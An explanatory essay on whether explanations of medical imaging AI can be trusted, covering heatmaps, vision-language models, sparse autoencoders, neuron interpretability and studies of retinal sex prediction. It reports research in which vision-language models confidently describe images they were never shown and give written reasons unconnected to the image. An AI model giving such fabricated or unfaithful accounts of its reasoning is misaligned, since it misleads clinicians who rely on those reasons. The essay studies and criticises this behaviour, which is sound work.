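Developers often choose a heatmap method because it is convenient or because a few examples look good. Maliagkani, Georgalas and colleagues (2026) chose more systematically in *Clinician-Centered Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI Heatmaps in OCT-Based Retinal Disease Classification*. Their network classified cross-sectional scans of the retina as normal or as one of five diseases, and was right on 91.8 per cent of scans from an outside clinic. An ophthalmologist and an AI specialist narrowed 12 versions of the heatmap to three. Then 21 ophthalmologists rated, on ten scans, how well the highlighted regions fitted the model's diagnosis.

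| Heatmap | Favourable ratings |
|---|---|
| TRAST, the researchers' own method | 61.0% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 24.3% |
| A blend of Grad-CAM and a method like TRAST | 20.5% |

TRAST highlights the parts of a scan whose internal description in the network differs most from that of the whole scan. The calculation does not use the score for any diagnosis, so the map would be the same if the network's last layer had produced a different diagnosis. TRAST may have received the highest ratings only because diseased tissue tends to stand out from the rest of the retina. Maliagkani and colleagues state that the ratings measure the maps' plausibility, not their faithfulness to the model.

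The first round of selection could also have penalized faithful maps. The two reviewers had instructions to mark down any map that highlighted the background outside the retina, which makes sense if the aim is to find maps that doctors will accept. But if the network had relied on lettering at the edge of the scan, a faithful map would have highlighted it, and the reviewers would have rejected the method that exposed the problem.

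For a disease that ophthalmologists can see, their approval of a heatmap is some evidence that it is faithful, because an accurate network probably uses some of the signs they know. When a model detects something that experts cannot see, their approval can be evidence that the map is unfaithful. Suppose half of all heatmaps are faithful, and experts approve 30 per cent of the unfaithful ones because they happen to highlight something sensible. If the model uses familiar signs, experts might approve 80 per cent of the faithful maps, and 73 per cent of the maps they approve would then be faithful. If the model uses something they don't know about, they might approve only 20 per cent of the faithful maps, and only 40 per cent of the maps they approve would be faithful.

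Some networks can recognise a person's sex from a retinal photograph. If a heatmap for one of these networks highlighted the optic disc, it would look reasonable to an ophthalmologist, but an edge detector would highlight the disc too, because it has a sharp edge. A faithful map might mark an ordinary-looking stretch of retina, and the ophthalmologist might well dismiss it as a bad map. A deletion test would be a fairer check because it does not depend on anyone's idea of the right answer.

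### Reasons in words

A vision-language model, which takes in images and text and replies in text, can name a pattern as well as its location, such as "a round, dense mass in the lower right lung." But it can also write this without having used any such mass, or even any image, to reach its answer.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about pictures without showing them the pictures. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, have since been superseded. On average, they confidently described details of the missing picture more than 60 per cent of the time. Across six standard tests of visual understanding, four models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their usual accuracy without any images.

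The team also trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers from a chest X-ray test. Using only clues in the wording, it beat the radiologists' average score by more than 10 per cent on new questions. Its written explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from those in the answer key. Asadi and colleagues argue that neither accuracy nor a fluent explanation shows that a model has used the image, though they do not claim that models never use images.

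A stricter check is to swap the image for one that calls for a different answer. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Readiness* with 40 multiple-choice questions from a medical journal, and GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3 to 51.7 per cent. They interpret the drop as evidence that the model relies on shallow associations. But a model that ignored the image would have kept its old answers, nearly all of which were now wrong, so the result also suggests that GPT-5 often did use the image. The models' written reasons were less reliable, and the researchers found correct answers accompanied by descriptions of features that were not in the image.

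Swapping the whole image changes everything in it at once. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) removed only the lesion and filled the gap to match its surroundings. They tested nine commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 219 images ranging from colonoscopy pictures to brain scans. As a control, they edited an area of the same shape elsewhere in each image and left the lesion intact.

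The models correctly reported the lesion on 83 to 89 per cent of the original images. After the researchers erased it, the models still reported it on 41 to 62 per cent. They never reported one on a plain grey image, so their answers depended at least partly on the picture. They may have inferred the lesion from its surroundings, or the erasure may have left traces. Specialists checked 36 of the erased images and judged the erasure successful in 20. On those 20, the models still reported a lesion 43 per cent of the time. The sample is small, but it suggests that visible traces do not fully explain the result.

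The models in this test answered yes or no, and Gurram and colleagues did not examine written reasons. Still, if a model reports a polyp that is no longer there, any reason describing the polyp would be false.

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, found a similar result in systems with public weights. They replaced each X-ray with one from a patient who had the opposite finding. The four systems that used the image at all changed only 48 to 60 per cent of their correct answers. LLaVA-Med, a medical model, answered yes to every question, whatever the X-ray showed.

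Written reasons can still affect a model's answer. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal and Mahanta (2026) had two medical models reason in writing about a scan, then changed one clinical detail in the text, such as "left" to "right". They made each model continue from the altered text to an answer. The answer changed to match the edit in 73.5 per cent of cases for LLaVA-Med and 61.6 per cent for Google's MedGemma.

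A model's stated reasons are faithful only if they come from the image and its answer follows from them. LLaVA-Med shows that a model can meet the second condition without the first. Its answers mostly followed its written reasoning in Bhowal and Mahanta's test, but in the test by Lotfinia and colleagues they did not depend on the X-ray at all. The two studies used different questions, so the comparison is rough.

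Models learn to describe scans from what people have written about them, so a model that detects something unknown to experts would have no existing description to draw on. For example, nobody has written a description of how a pancreas looks a year before a tumour becomes visible. A model that could detect this would have to either invent a description that no doctor could recognise or give a familiar reason, which would probably sound better but would not be the real one.

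### Catching gross errors

An imperfect explanation can still expose a bad mistake. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search. It did well on more pictures from the same search, but was right only 82 per cent of the time on a more balanced test. Grad-CAM heatmaps showed it was relying on faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. The team added female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of pictures the same and retrained the network. Its accuracy on the balanced test rose to 90 per cent.

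A heatmap that highlights a text label in the corner of an X-ray is useful even if the developer doesn't trust the map, because she can cover the label and see whether the score changes. A false alarm takes only a few minutes to rule out. A map that highlights nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence, since the model may be using the wrong feature in the right part of the image, or the heatmap method may have missed the label.

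Written reasons can expose gross errors too. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced the X-rays with a photograph of a cat, Google's Gemma 4 replied 1,562 times, "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest." That reason was true and would alert a hospital that had sent the wrong file. But when they substituted an X-ray from a patient with the opposite finding, the model kept 46 per cent of its correct answers, so its reasons would be far less likely to alert a hospital that had sent the wrong patient's X-ray.

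Explanations may also create trust for the wrong reason. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 54 online workers heatmaps from two networks that had both given the right answer. The workers rated the more accurate network as more reliable, by 1.27 points on a scale from −2 to 2 with Guided Grad-CAM and by 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation. The team took this as evidence that the maps help people trust the better model. But both kinds of map barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights, and the two networks had different designs, so the workers may have been reacting more to the designs than to what the networks had learned.

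## Can researchers read the pattern from inside the network?

A heatmap only marks a place in the image, and a model's written reason can be made up. Interpretability researchers also try to work out more directly which patterns a network responds to by examining the numbers inside it. If this worked, a doctor could learn that a pancreas model had responded to, say, a coarser texture near the main duct, and could ask whether that made sense.

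### Why single units are hard to read

Researchers can start with the network's units, or neurons. Each neuron produces a number, and researchers can collect the images for which that number is highest. Sometimes the images have something obvious in common, but often they don't. In InceptionV1, an early image classifier, one neuron responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

For years, the leading explanation was superposition, the overlap between stored features that Gorton and Lewis blame for adversarial examples. Suppose a layer has only two units but has to record three findings on a chest X-ray. It can give each finding its own pair of values:

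- fluid: (0.87, 0.5)
- an enlarged heart: (−0.87, 0.5)
- a tube: (0, −1)

The second unit rises by 0.5 for either fluid or an enlarged heart, so anyone who studied only that unit would think it mixed two unrelated things. The two units together do identify the finding. Multiplying the layer's values by a finding's values, one by one, and adding the results gives a score for that finding. If only fluid is present, the score is 1 for fluid and −0.5 for each of the others. But if all three findings are present, the layer's values cancel out to (0, 0) and the information is lost. So a network can store features this way only if few of them are present at once.

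### What a sparse autoencoder does

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to undo the overlap. It rewrites the first network's internal numbers as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. If *x* is the list of numbers that a layer produces for an image, or for one patch of it, a common version works like this:

*z* = TopK(*W*₁(*x* − *b*) + *c*)

*x̂* = *W*₂*z* + *b*

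error = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖²

The first line encodes the original list of numbers. The weights *W*₁ and the constants *b* and *c* give every feature in the dictionary a value, and TopK keeps the *k* largest and sets the rest to zero. The second line decodes the result by adding up the patterns of the surviving features in proportion to their values. Each column of *W*₂ is one feature's pattern of internal numbers, like (0.87, 0.5) for fluid. Training reduces the error, which is the sum of the squared differences between the original list and the rebuilt one. An older version has no fixed *k*. It sets negative values to zero and adds a penalty to the error for the total size of the values in *z*, so every active feature increases the penalty.

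This calculation uses no labels, so a sign that no radiologist has ever described could, in principle, get its own entry in the dictionary. The method has had some success on everyday photographs. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied it to the early layers of the cat-and-car network and found that at least some neurons that had seemed unreadable helped to represent features that people could understand.

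The dictionary is only an approximation, though. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) built dictionaries for six image models. Most of the dictionaries had 7,680 features, of which the autoencoder kept 38 for each patch. The rebuilt numbers captured 71 to 90 per cent of the variation in the originals. A faint cue could easily be in the missing part, because leaving the cue out would barely raise the error.

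Chance also affects which features the dictionary contains. When the team trained a second autoencoder on each model from a different random start, only 50 to 84 per cent of the original features had a reasonably close match in the new dictionary. Some of the unmatched features may reflect the autoencoder more than the model.

### From a feature to a test

Once they have a dictionary, researchers can study a feature in three steps.

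1. **Inspect it.** They collect the images in which the feature has its highest values, often with heatmaps that show where it is active.
2. **Name it.** A person or a language model describes what those images have in common.
3. **Change it.** They subtract the feature from the layer's numbers, run the remaining layers as usual and see whether the prediction changes.

The subtraction in the third step is

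*x*′ = *x* − *zᵢwᵢ*

where *zᵢ* is the feature's value and *wᵢ* is its column in *W*₂. Suppose that removing a feature called "tube" lowers a model's score for a collapsed lung from 0.9 to 0.3. The model was then relying on that feature, whether or not "tube" is the right name for it. If the score stays at 0.9, the model may record tubes without using them for this diagnosis, or another feature may do the same job.

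Researchers also have to choose the right layer. A network trained to tell men's retinas from women's probably has a strong feature for "male" near the end. The images that activate it most would all be photographs of men's retinas, and an ophthalmologist would learn nothing from them. The cues the network uses to identify sex would be in earlier layers, and there might be hundreds of weak ones.

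### Can people understand the features?

Colin and colleagues tested the first two steps on members of the public. Earlier studies had shown people example images for a unit and asked which of two new images would also activate it. This was a poor test because people could often choose correctly by elimination. When the team replaced the informative examples with images that revealed almost nothing about the unit, people still chose correctly 60.0 per cent of the time for one model and 53.6 per cent for another, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

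They therefore designed two tasks with no wrong option to eliminate. In both, people saw an artificial picture that strongly activated a feature, nine photographs that also activated it, and heatmaps of where it was active in each. Some people then clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new photograph. Others described the feature in a sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. About 440 people took part, and the analysis used about 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed checks on attention and understanding.

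Two of the six models, ViT-S and ViT-B, had learned from labelled photographs. The other four were foundation models. CLIP and SigLIP had learned to match pictures to captions, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 from pictures alone. The features were the three most important to the model's answer on each of 559 photographs.

| Model | Location score (chance = 50) | Location score with another heatmap method | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence |
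|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, a model of about the same size. Their descriptions also matched the images less well, as scored by a separate model. The size of the gap in location scores is less certain, because the clicks were scored against a heatmap. With a different heatmap method, ViT-B stayed first, but its lead over DINOv3 and CLIP shrank from about 6 points to less than 2. The result is much more certain for SigLIP and DINOv2.

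People were most confident about DINOv2's features, although DINOv2 came last for both location and agreement. A doctor may therefore feel sure that she understands what a feature means and still be wrong.

Colin and colleagues also conclude that a model's interpretability is unrelated to its capability, but their evidence is weak. With only six models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.8 in either direction to be statistically significant. The correlations between interpretability and two standard measures of capability ranged from −0.48 to −0.77, which all point towards better models being harder to understand. On a third measure, the correlations were close to zero. The study can't rule out a moderate trade-off, and the team acknowledges that six models give it little statistical power.

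They suggest that foundation models may have developed "superhuman" features, which help with the task but make no sense to an observer, much like the fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied. But another of their results offers a more mundane possible explanation. Models whose features were active in small, definite spots were much easier to understand than those with features spread over the image. Ease of understanding had a correlation of 0.91 with the location score and 0.99 with how well the descriptions fitted.

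This is discouraging for the detections that experts can't explain. The information about race in chest X-rays is spread over the whole image, and a slight difference in brightness across the retina would be too. Such patterns seem likely to produce the features that people find hardest to understand. Specialists might do better than the public, but they would be looking at patterns they had never learned to notice.

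### Two dictionaries for chest X-rays

Medical researchers have begun to build their own dictionaries. In *MEDSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) studied MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and radiologists' reports on them. Their autoencoder turned the 512 numbers in MedCLIP's last layer into 8,192 features. On average, about 16 features were active for each image, and 30 per cent of the dictionary was never active.

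MedGemma, Google's medical model, named the features. For each one, it received 15 X-rays with the highest values and 15 from the middle of the ranking, and described what they shared. To check the description, the researchers gave MedGemma 30 X-rays that activated the feature and 30 that did not, and asked it which ones matched. It scored above 70 per cent for 21 different descriptions, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. Only two of MedCLIP's original units reached that level.

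That comparison favors the dictionary, which had 16 times as many entries as the layer had units. But the 21 exclude duplicates, and the dictionary also had a larger share of high scores overall. The gain was smaller on a second measure, which describes how evenly a unit's correlations are spread over 14 diagnostic labels, from 0 for a single label to 3.8 for all of them equally. The average fell only from 2.38 to 2.25.

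All 21 descriptions would be familiar to a radiologist. They include fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart, and two just mean "normal". Some could still be useful. One describes a collapsed right lung with "multiple lines/tubes in place", which resembles the known shortcut of using the tube to detect the collapsed lung. A researcher could test whether this feature responds to the lung or the tube. Renzulli and colleagues also cite earlier work that used sparse autoencoders to find biases in the training images of a melanoma model.

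Their own study stopped at the second step. They did not alter any features to see whether MedCLIP's output changed, and they used MedGemma both to generate the names and to evaluate them. They say medical experts still need to check the results.

In *CXR-LanIC*, Tang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tried to build the explanation into the diagnosis. They trained an ordinary network to detect five findings, such as an enlarged heart, and then trained 100 transcoders, relatives of the sparse autoencoder that use one set of internal numbers to predict another. Each transcoder had 15,000 features and used only the 32 strongest at a time. From the resulting 1.5 million candidates, the team selected about 5,000 patterns, including 800 related to the heart, 400 to medical devices and 500 to artefacts. A separate, simple classifier then diagnoses each finding with a weighted sum of 20 to 50 patterns,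 so a doctor could see how much each pattern contributed and look at ten X-rays that show it.

This makes the new classifier easier to follow, but it is a separate model and may reach the same answer as the original network for different reasons. The patterns also have no names yet. Tang and colleagues plan to have a language model describe them and radiologists check the explanations for 100 cases.

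A more basic difficulty is that the transcoders received the radiologist's written report as well as the X-ray. A pattern might depend on the word "effusion" in the report rather than on anything in the image. Such a pattern would not help with a new X-ray, which has no report until somebody has read it.

Neither study reported a sign that was new to medicine. This is only weak evidence that the method can't find one, because both studies started from models that were unlikely to contain any. MedCLIP was trained on radiologists' reports, and the network in CXR-LanIC was trained on labels that a program had extracted from such reports. Tang and colleagues also reviewed the candidate patterns by hand and gave priority to those that fitted the five findings and known anatomy, which would tend to remove anything unfamiliar. Researchers would be much more likely to find a new sign in a network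 trained on later diagnoses or on patients' own reports of pain.

### Naming what nobody has named

Even if a dictionary did contain an unknown sign, researchers might not recognise it. Some naming methods, as Renzulli and colleagues describe, compare each feature with a fixed list of words such as "hair" and "pink", and choose the closest. The closest word may still be a poor match. If an unknown texture has a similarity of 0.31 to "oedema" (fluid in the lung tissue), 0.28 to "scarring" and less to everything else on the list, the method will label it oedema. If the researchers require a similarity of at least 0.5, the texture gets no name, and it is left out of the study if they keep only the named features.

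A language model can write any description, but it is also likely to produce a familiar one. A check like the one with MedGemma might not reveal a wrong name, because an unknown sign may often occur together with a known one.

For example, suppose MedGemma calls the unknown texture "oedema". Of the 30 X-rays that activate the feature, 22 happen to show oedema, and so do 5 of the 30 that don't activate it. If MedGemma recognises oedema perfectly, it will classify 22 of the first group and 25 of the second correctly, which is 78 per cent. Only one of the 21 descriptions in the MedCLIP study scored higher. Nothing in the procedure prevents a wrong description from scoring this well. Nobody can say how often it would happen, because neither chest X-ray study tested its method on a sign unknown to medicine.

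Experts can misname a feature even when they recognize everything in the pictures. The cat-and-car neuron may be an example. Nick Cammarata, who helped pioneer the study of single neurons, now thinks it responds to a V shape found in both cats and cars, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). If he is right, researchers spent years describing one pattern as two.

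Leaving an unfamiliar feature unnamed would be safer. Researchers can identify it by a number and a set of example images, and check whether its value varies with the patient's age, the make of the scanner or a later diagnosis. That would at least let them keep track of it until they can test it on people and on new data.

### Are neurons readable after all?

The V shape is part of a larger argument that researchers gave up on single neurons too early. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that faults in InceptionV1's design, not superposition, had made its later layers messy. He retrained the network with an improved design but the same size and training images. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100 per cent in the new version. He also estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in one language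 model have a single main job, if positive and negative values count separately. He calls all this a working hypothesis.

Anthropic's fellowship programme produced similar evidence a month later. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates each neuron in a language model and what the neuron adds to the output. One neuron was active for both a password-cracking tool and a Gospel writer, and it added the same word, "John", in both cases. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or less of the cases they sampled.

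In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and other colleagues of Cammarata at the company Goodfire tested written descriptions of neurons in another language model. A judge given only a neuron's description could tell passages that activated that neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. They accept that some neurons do mix unrelated things.

If neurons are readable, researchers can study a network directly, without using an autoencoder that loses some information and adds some. They would still have many neurons to read. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a writer called inneratom-ai measured how many neurons each of 23 language models needed to keep its predictions nearly unchanged. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total, and the largest model in one family needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Jacob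 Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of what goes on inside the best models.

Most of this evidence comes from language models. The main exception is Cammarata's new InceptionV1, which sorts photographs of everyday things. People can recognise what its neurons detect because they already know those things. In a network that detects early pancreatic cancer, every neuron could detect exactly one pattern and a radiologist could still be unable to name any of them.

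### Explaining the model and explaining the world

A correct name for the pattern would also answer only part of a doctor's question. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, object that interpretability is about "interpreting the *model*, not the *world*". They give the example of networks trained on the orbits of planets. The networks predicted the planets' paths accurately, but researchers who examined them found that they had not learned Newton's laws. Even a perfect explanation of such a network would not teach anyone why planets move as they do.

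Their other examples come from biology. Models of gene activity recorded which genes tend to be active together, not which genes control others, and were no better than simple methods at predicting what happens when scientists alter a gene. Protein models did better. Sparse autoencoders found features in them that matched real structures, such as the places where a protein binds to other molecules, but biologists already knew about those structures.

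None of these examples involves images, but REDMOD, the Mayo Clinic's pancreas model, illustrates the objection. Its makers know what its 40 texture measurements are without using a sparse autoencoder, but they don't know what in the pancreas, if anything, produces those textures.

The objection matters less when the question is about the model itself. If a hospital wants to know whether its software relies on chest tubes to detect collapsed lungs, changing a feature inside the network is a good way to find out, and doing so doesn't require a theory of the condition.

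Posner and colleagues go further and argue that the main obstacle is that models often fail to learn how the world works, not that they are hard to read. They want developers to train models to represent causes from the start, and their paper offers a blueprint. Medicine may not need this much, because doctors can act on a sign without knowing how the disease produces it, as long as the sign comes from the patient and also appears on another hospital's scanner.

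Reading the network can't establish either of those things, but it can make them much easier to investigate. The network that predicted knee pain, for example, outputs only a score. If researchers could isolate the feature driving it and see where in the knee that feature was active, they could look at the same spot on an MRI scan.

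## Can a hidden pattern be turned into knowledge that people can test?

Anyone with enough photographs can check the claim that men's retinas have more branching blood vessels than women's. A network's score for "male" can be right or wrong about one patient, but it doesn't reveal what men's eyes have in common. Several teams have tried to turn such scores into testable claims. They use the network to suggest possible patterns, describe a pattern in words, and test that description on images the network has never processed.

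### Altering one thing at a time

A counterfactual image is a version of an image altered in one respect, so that people can see what changes the AI's score, not just where it is in the image. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) used a program called StylEx to make such images in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*.

1. They trained an ordinary classifier, for instance to predict low haemoglobin from a photograph of the outer eye. They wanted an AUC of about 0.8, because there is little point in explaining a network that has learned little.
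2. They trained an image generator. One part turns each image into a list of numbers, and another part turns the list back into an image. Training penalises the generator if the rebuilt image looks different from the original, and also if the classifier gives it a different score. The second penalty discourages the generator from dropping faint signs of disease.
3. The program raised or lowered one number on the list, rebuilt the image and ran the classifier again. It did this for every number on many images. It kept the numbers, or attributes, that most often moved the score by more than 0.15, and rejected any that pushed it up on some images and down on others.
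4. A panel compared images with each attribute turned up and down. It included an eye doctor, a chest radiologist, engineers and social scientists, who described the change and suggested why it might help the classifier.

| Image | Prediction | AUC | A change that raised the score | The panel's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer eye | Cataract | 0.87 | Spokes in the lens | Known sign |
| Outer eye | Low haemoglobin | 0.79 | Thicker eyeliner | Confounder |
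| Outer eye | High long-term blood sugar | 0.70 | Paler edge of the eyelid | Possibly new |
| Retina | Male sex | 0.94 | More visible vessels behind the retina | Possibly new |
| Retina | Smoking | 0.71 | Wider veins | Known sign |
| Retina | High blood pressure | 0.78 | Narrower arteries | Known sign |
| Chest X-ray | Any abnormality | 0.97 | Enlarged left side of the heart | Known sign |
| Chest X-ray | Black race | 0.96 | More conspicuous bones | Unclear |

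The known signs are a check on the method, because StylEx was not given the information that some cataracts have spokes. The eyeliner is a confounder, which means it goes along with low haemoglobin without being a sign of it. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, and thicker eyeliner also raised the classifier's score for "female". Doctors look for low haemoglobin by checking for pallor in the lining of the eyelids, so a coarse heatmap over the lid would have seemed reassuring.

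The panel's explanations are weaker evidence than the images. Collarbones sit higher on bedside X-rays, and the panel expected Black patients to have more of those, so higher collarbones should have raised the score for Black race, but they lowered it. The panel then pointed out that white patients were over-represented among the bedside X-rays in this collection. That may well be right, but the panel could have explained either result, so its explanation has not yet been tested.

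DeGrave and Janizek, who had exposed the shortcuts in COVID-19 models, later worked with dermatologists to apply a similar approach to skin cancer. The images they generated showed that five classifiers of skin lesions used the pigment patterns dermatologists look for, but also the photograph's colour balance and the texture of the surrounding skin.

All of these are findings about classifiers. To learn whether men's eyes really differ from women's, somebody has to measure eyes.

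### Vessels or colour?

Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, predicted sex from retinal photographs without using a neural network. They photographed 112 healthy young volunteers in Japan and took 39 measurements that eye doctors already had names for. These included the angles of the main vessels, the shape of the optic disc, and the amounts of red, green and blue in eight circles around it. A weighted sum of a few of these measurements achieved an AUC of 0.78. The paper also calls this an accuracy of 77.9 per cent. That would be less impressive, because 76 of the volunteers were men, so calling everyone a man would have been right 68 per cent of the time.

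The women's retinas were greener and bluer around the disc than the men's, and an artery ran closer to the macula. Yamashita and colleagues suggest that men have a thinner choroid, the layer behind the retina, so more of its red vessels show through. Women's eyeballs tend to be shaped more like a rugby ball, which would draw the arteries inwards.

Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) replied in a letter with the same title. They had started with a network that identified sex correctly in 82.9 per cent of photographs from the UK Biobank. When they moved a grey square across 120 photographs, the network's score changed most when the square covered the area around the optic disc. They then drew boxes around the disc and fovea in 15,000 photographs, but the size and position of the boxes hardly separated men from women.

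The team also tested whether the network was detecting a mosaic pattern in the retina. Women usually have two X chromosomes, and each cell switches one off at random, which might create such a pattern. People with Turner syndrome are female but have only one X, so they would lack the mosaic. The network classified 33 of 36 photographs of people with the syndrome as female, so it was evidently not relying on a mosaic. After looking through hundreds of photographs, the team eventually noticed the angles between the vessels.

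The two teams agreed about vessels but disagreed about colour, where Dieck and colleagues found no difference. Dieck's team accepts that this is probably because it adjusted the contrast of every photograph before training, which evens out colour. Later work with StylEx gives some support to Yamashita's team. More visible choroid vessels, which a thinner choroid would produce, raised the score for "male" in British photographs, although Lang's panel thought this finding contradicted earlier research.

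This difference might still not be due to sex itself. The Japanese men had longer eyes than the women, averaging 25.7 millimetres against 24.8, and Lang's panel suspected that eye length or pigmentation explained its own result. Comparing men and women with equally long eyes would help show whether eye length accounts for the difference.

Dieck and colleagues also tried to teach people what they had found. In an online quiz, 210 people read a tutorial on vessel angles, practised on 50 photographs and then judged 50 more. They were right 54 per cent of the time on average, and the best scored around 70 per cent. Even the best scores are weak evidence of learning, because if all 210 had guessed, the chance that at least one would get 35 out of 50 was about even.

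### From fourteen guesses to five findings

Testing dozens of measurements on the same eyes also raises the risk of false positives. At the usual threshold, about two of Yamashita's 39 measurements would have looked significant by chance. Twenty-five did, but most of those were heavily overlapping measurements of colour, so a single chance result could have shown up in many of them.

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues raised this objection and designed a four-phase study to avoid the problem. In the first phase, they trained a network to predict sex from photographs of healthy eyes, taken from a public collection and from Vancouver General Hospital. They left out diseased eyes so that the network could not rely on diseases more common in one sex. Its AUC was 0.73 on new Vancouver photographs and 0.66 on new public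 ones.

In the second phase, the team looked for ideas in Guided Grad-CAM heatmaps and in photographs that a program had altered to make the network more likely to classify them as male or female. These heatmaps are unreliable as explanations, but the team used the pictures only as hints. In the "male" versions, thick tubes like blood vessels appeared and the optic disc became more prominent. The team turned these impressions into 14 guesses, each about something that software could measure.

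The third phase tested the guesses on 100 new photographs, and nine guesses advanced to the fourth phase. The fourth phase tested those nine on another 400 photographs, with a correction for the number of tests. The effects below are differences between men and women, measured in standard deviations.

| Guess about men's retinas | Effect in 100 photographs | Effect in 400 photographs | Confirmed? |
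|---|---|---|---|
| More vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| More vessel junctions | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Greater total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| More vessel cover in the upper quarter nearest the temple | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Darker ring around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Larger optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
| More vessel cover overall | 0.59 | 0.01 | No |
| Smaller vessel-free zone at the fovea | 0.55 | 0.02 | No |
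| More vessel cover in the lower quarter nearest the temple | 0.51 | 0.05 | No |

Every effect shrank in the larger set. This usually happens when researchers pick the biggest differences from a small sample, because some of those differences are large by chance. A team that had stopped after the third phase would have reported a larger optic disc as one of its strongest findings.

The five confirmed findings probably amount to two or three independent ones, since a tree of vessels with more branches will also have more junctions and a greater total length. The published p-values (the chances of seeing such differences by luck) match tests for a difference only in the predicted direction. Testing in one direction is defensible because the team made its predictions in advance, but the results for total length and the upper quarter would have missed the significance threshold if the tests had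 allowed for either direction.

The team then tried to teach the findings to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal images. Each person saw 100 pairs of retinal photographs, one from a man and one from a woman, and tried to pick the man's. Before training, the ophthalmologists were right 51.6 per cent of the time and the others 52.0 per cent, no better than chance. After about 15 minutes of training, the ophthalmologists scored 65.9 per cent and the others 66.2 per cent.

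The training combined a short presentation about the differences with 50 practice pairs, each followed by the right answer. No group practised without the presentation, so nobody can tell how much the presentation helped. Even if the five differences were independent, measuring them perfectly would identify the man in only about 65 per cent of pairs. People judging by eye reached 66 per cent, so they may have picked up something else during practice, or the quiz may have used easier photographs.

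### How much is still unexplained?

Picking the man from a pair is exactly the task AUC describes, so people's scores can be compared with networks' scores. Delavari and colleagues conclude that people ended up on a par with the network. That is roughly true, but the network was weak and was trained on far fewer images than the best networks.

In *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026) used a weighted sum of 42 named measurements of the eye to predict sex, with an AUC of 0.80. They studied 1,653 healthy eyes from people aged 40 or over on the Japanese island of Kumejima.

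The arithmetic for adding up faint, independent cues also works in reverse, which puts these results on one scale. If each cue separates men from women by a fifth of a standard deviation, the number needed for a given AUC is

*n* = 2 × (Φ⁻¹(AUC) / 0.2)²

where Φ⁻¹ turns a share of a bell curve back into a distance from its centre.

| Who or what made the prediction | AUC, or share of pairs | Equivalent number of cues |
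|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists before training | 0.52 | 0 |
| People after training | 0.66 | 8 or 9 |
| The network of Delavari and colleagues | 0.73 | 18 |
| The 42 measurements of Yamashita and colleagues | 0.80 | 37 |
| The network of Korot and colleagues | 0.93 | 109 |
| The network of Poplin and colleagues | 0.97 | 177 |

On this scale, the named measurements that software takes and combines contain about a fifth of the information the best network used. People had about a twentieth after training. The comparison is rough because each row comes from a different set of photographs.

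The unexplained part has two causes. The drop from 18 cues to 8 or 9 was lost between the network and the people it helped to teach. The much larger drop from 177 to 18 is mostly information the small network had never learned, so no explanation of that network could have revealed it. Ipek Oruc, who led the study, told the Djavad Mowafaghian Centre for Brain Health that people's scores below 100 per cent indicate that more differences remain to be found. The larger networks' scores are better evidence for this, because nobody has shown that 100 per cent is possible.

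### What judges see in a face

The same approach has worked on faces, which people have plenty of words to describe. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, studied how judges decide which defendants to jail before trial. An algorithm given only the pixels of a defendant's mug shot accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in these decisions. According to *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026), a paper on AI and measurement in economics, the defendants' recorded characteristics and known facial features left much of the signal in the mug shots unexplained.

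Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore generated pairs of artificial faces that differed mainly in the predicted chance of detention, and asked people what had changed. The survey *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) reports that two features emerged, "well-groomed" and "heavy-faced", and that judges were more likely to release defendants who had either one. Both features also predicted decisions in cases the researchers had set aside for testing.

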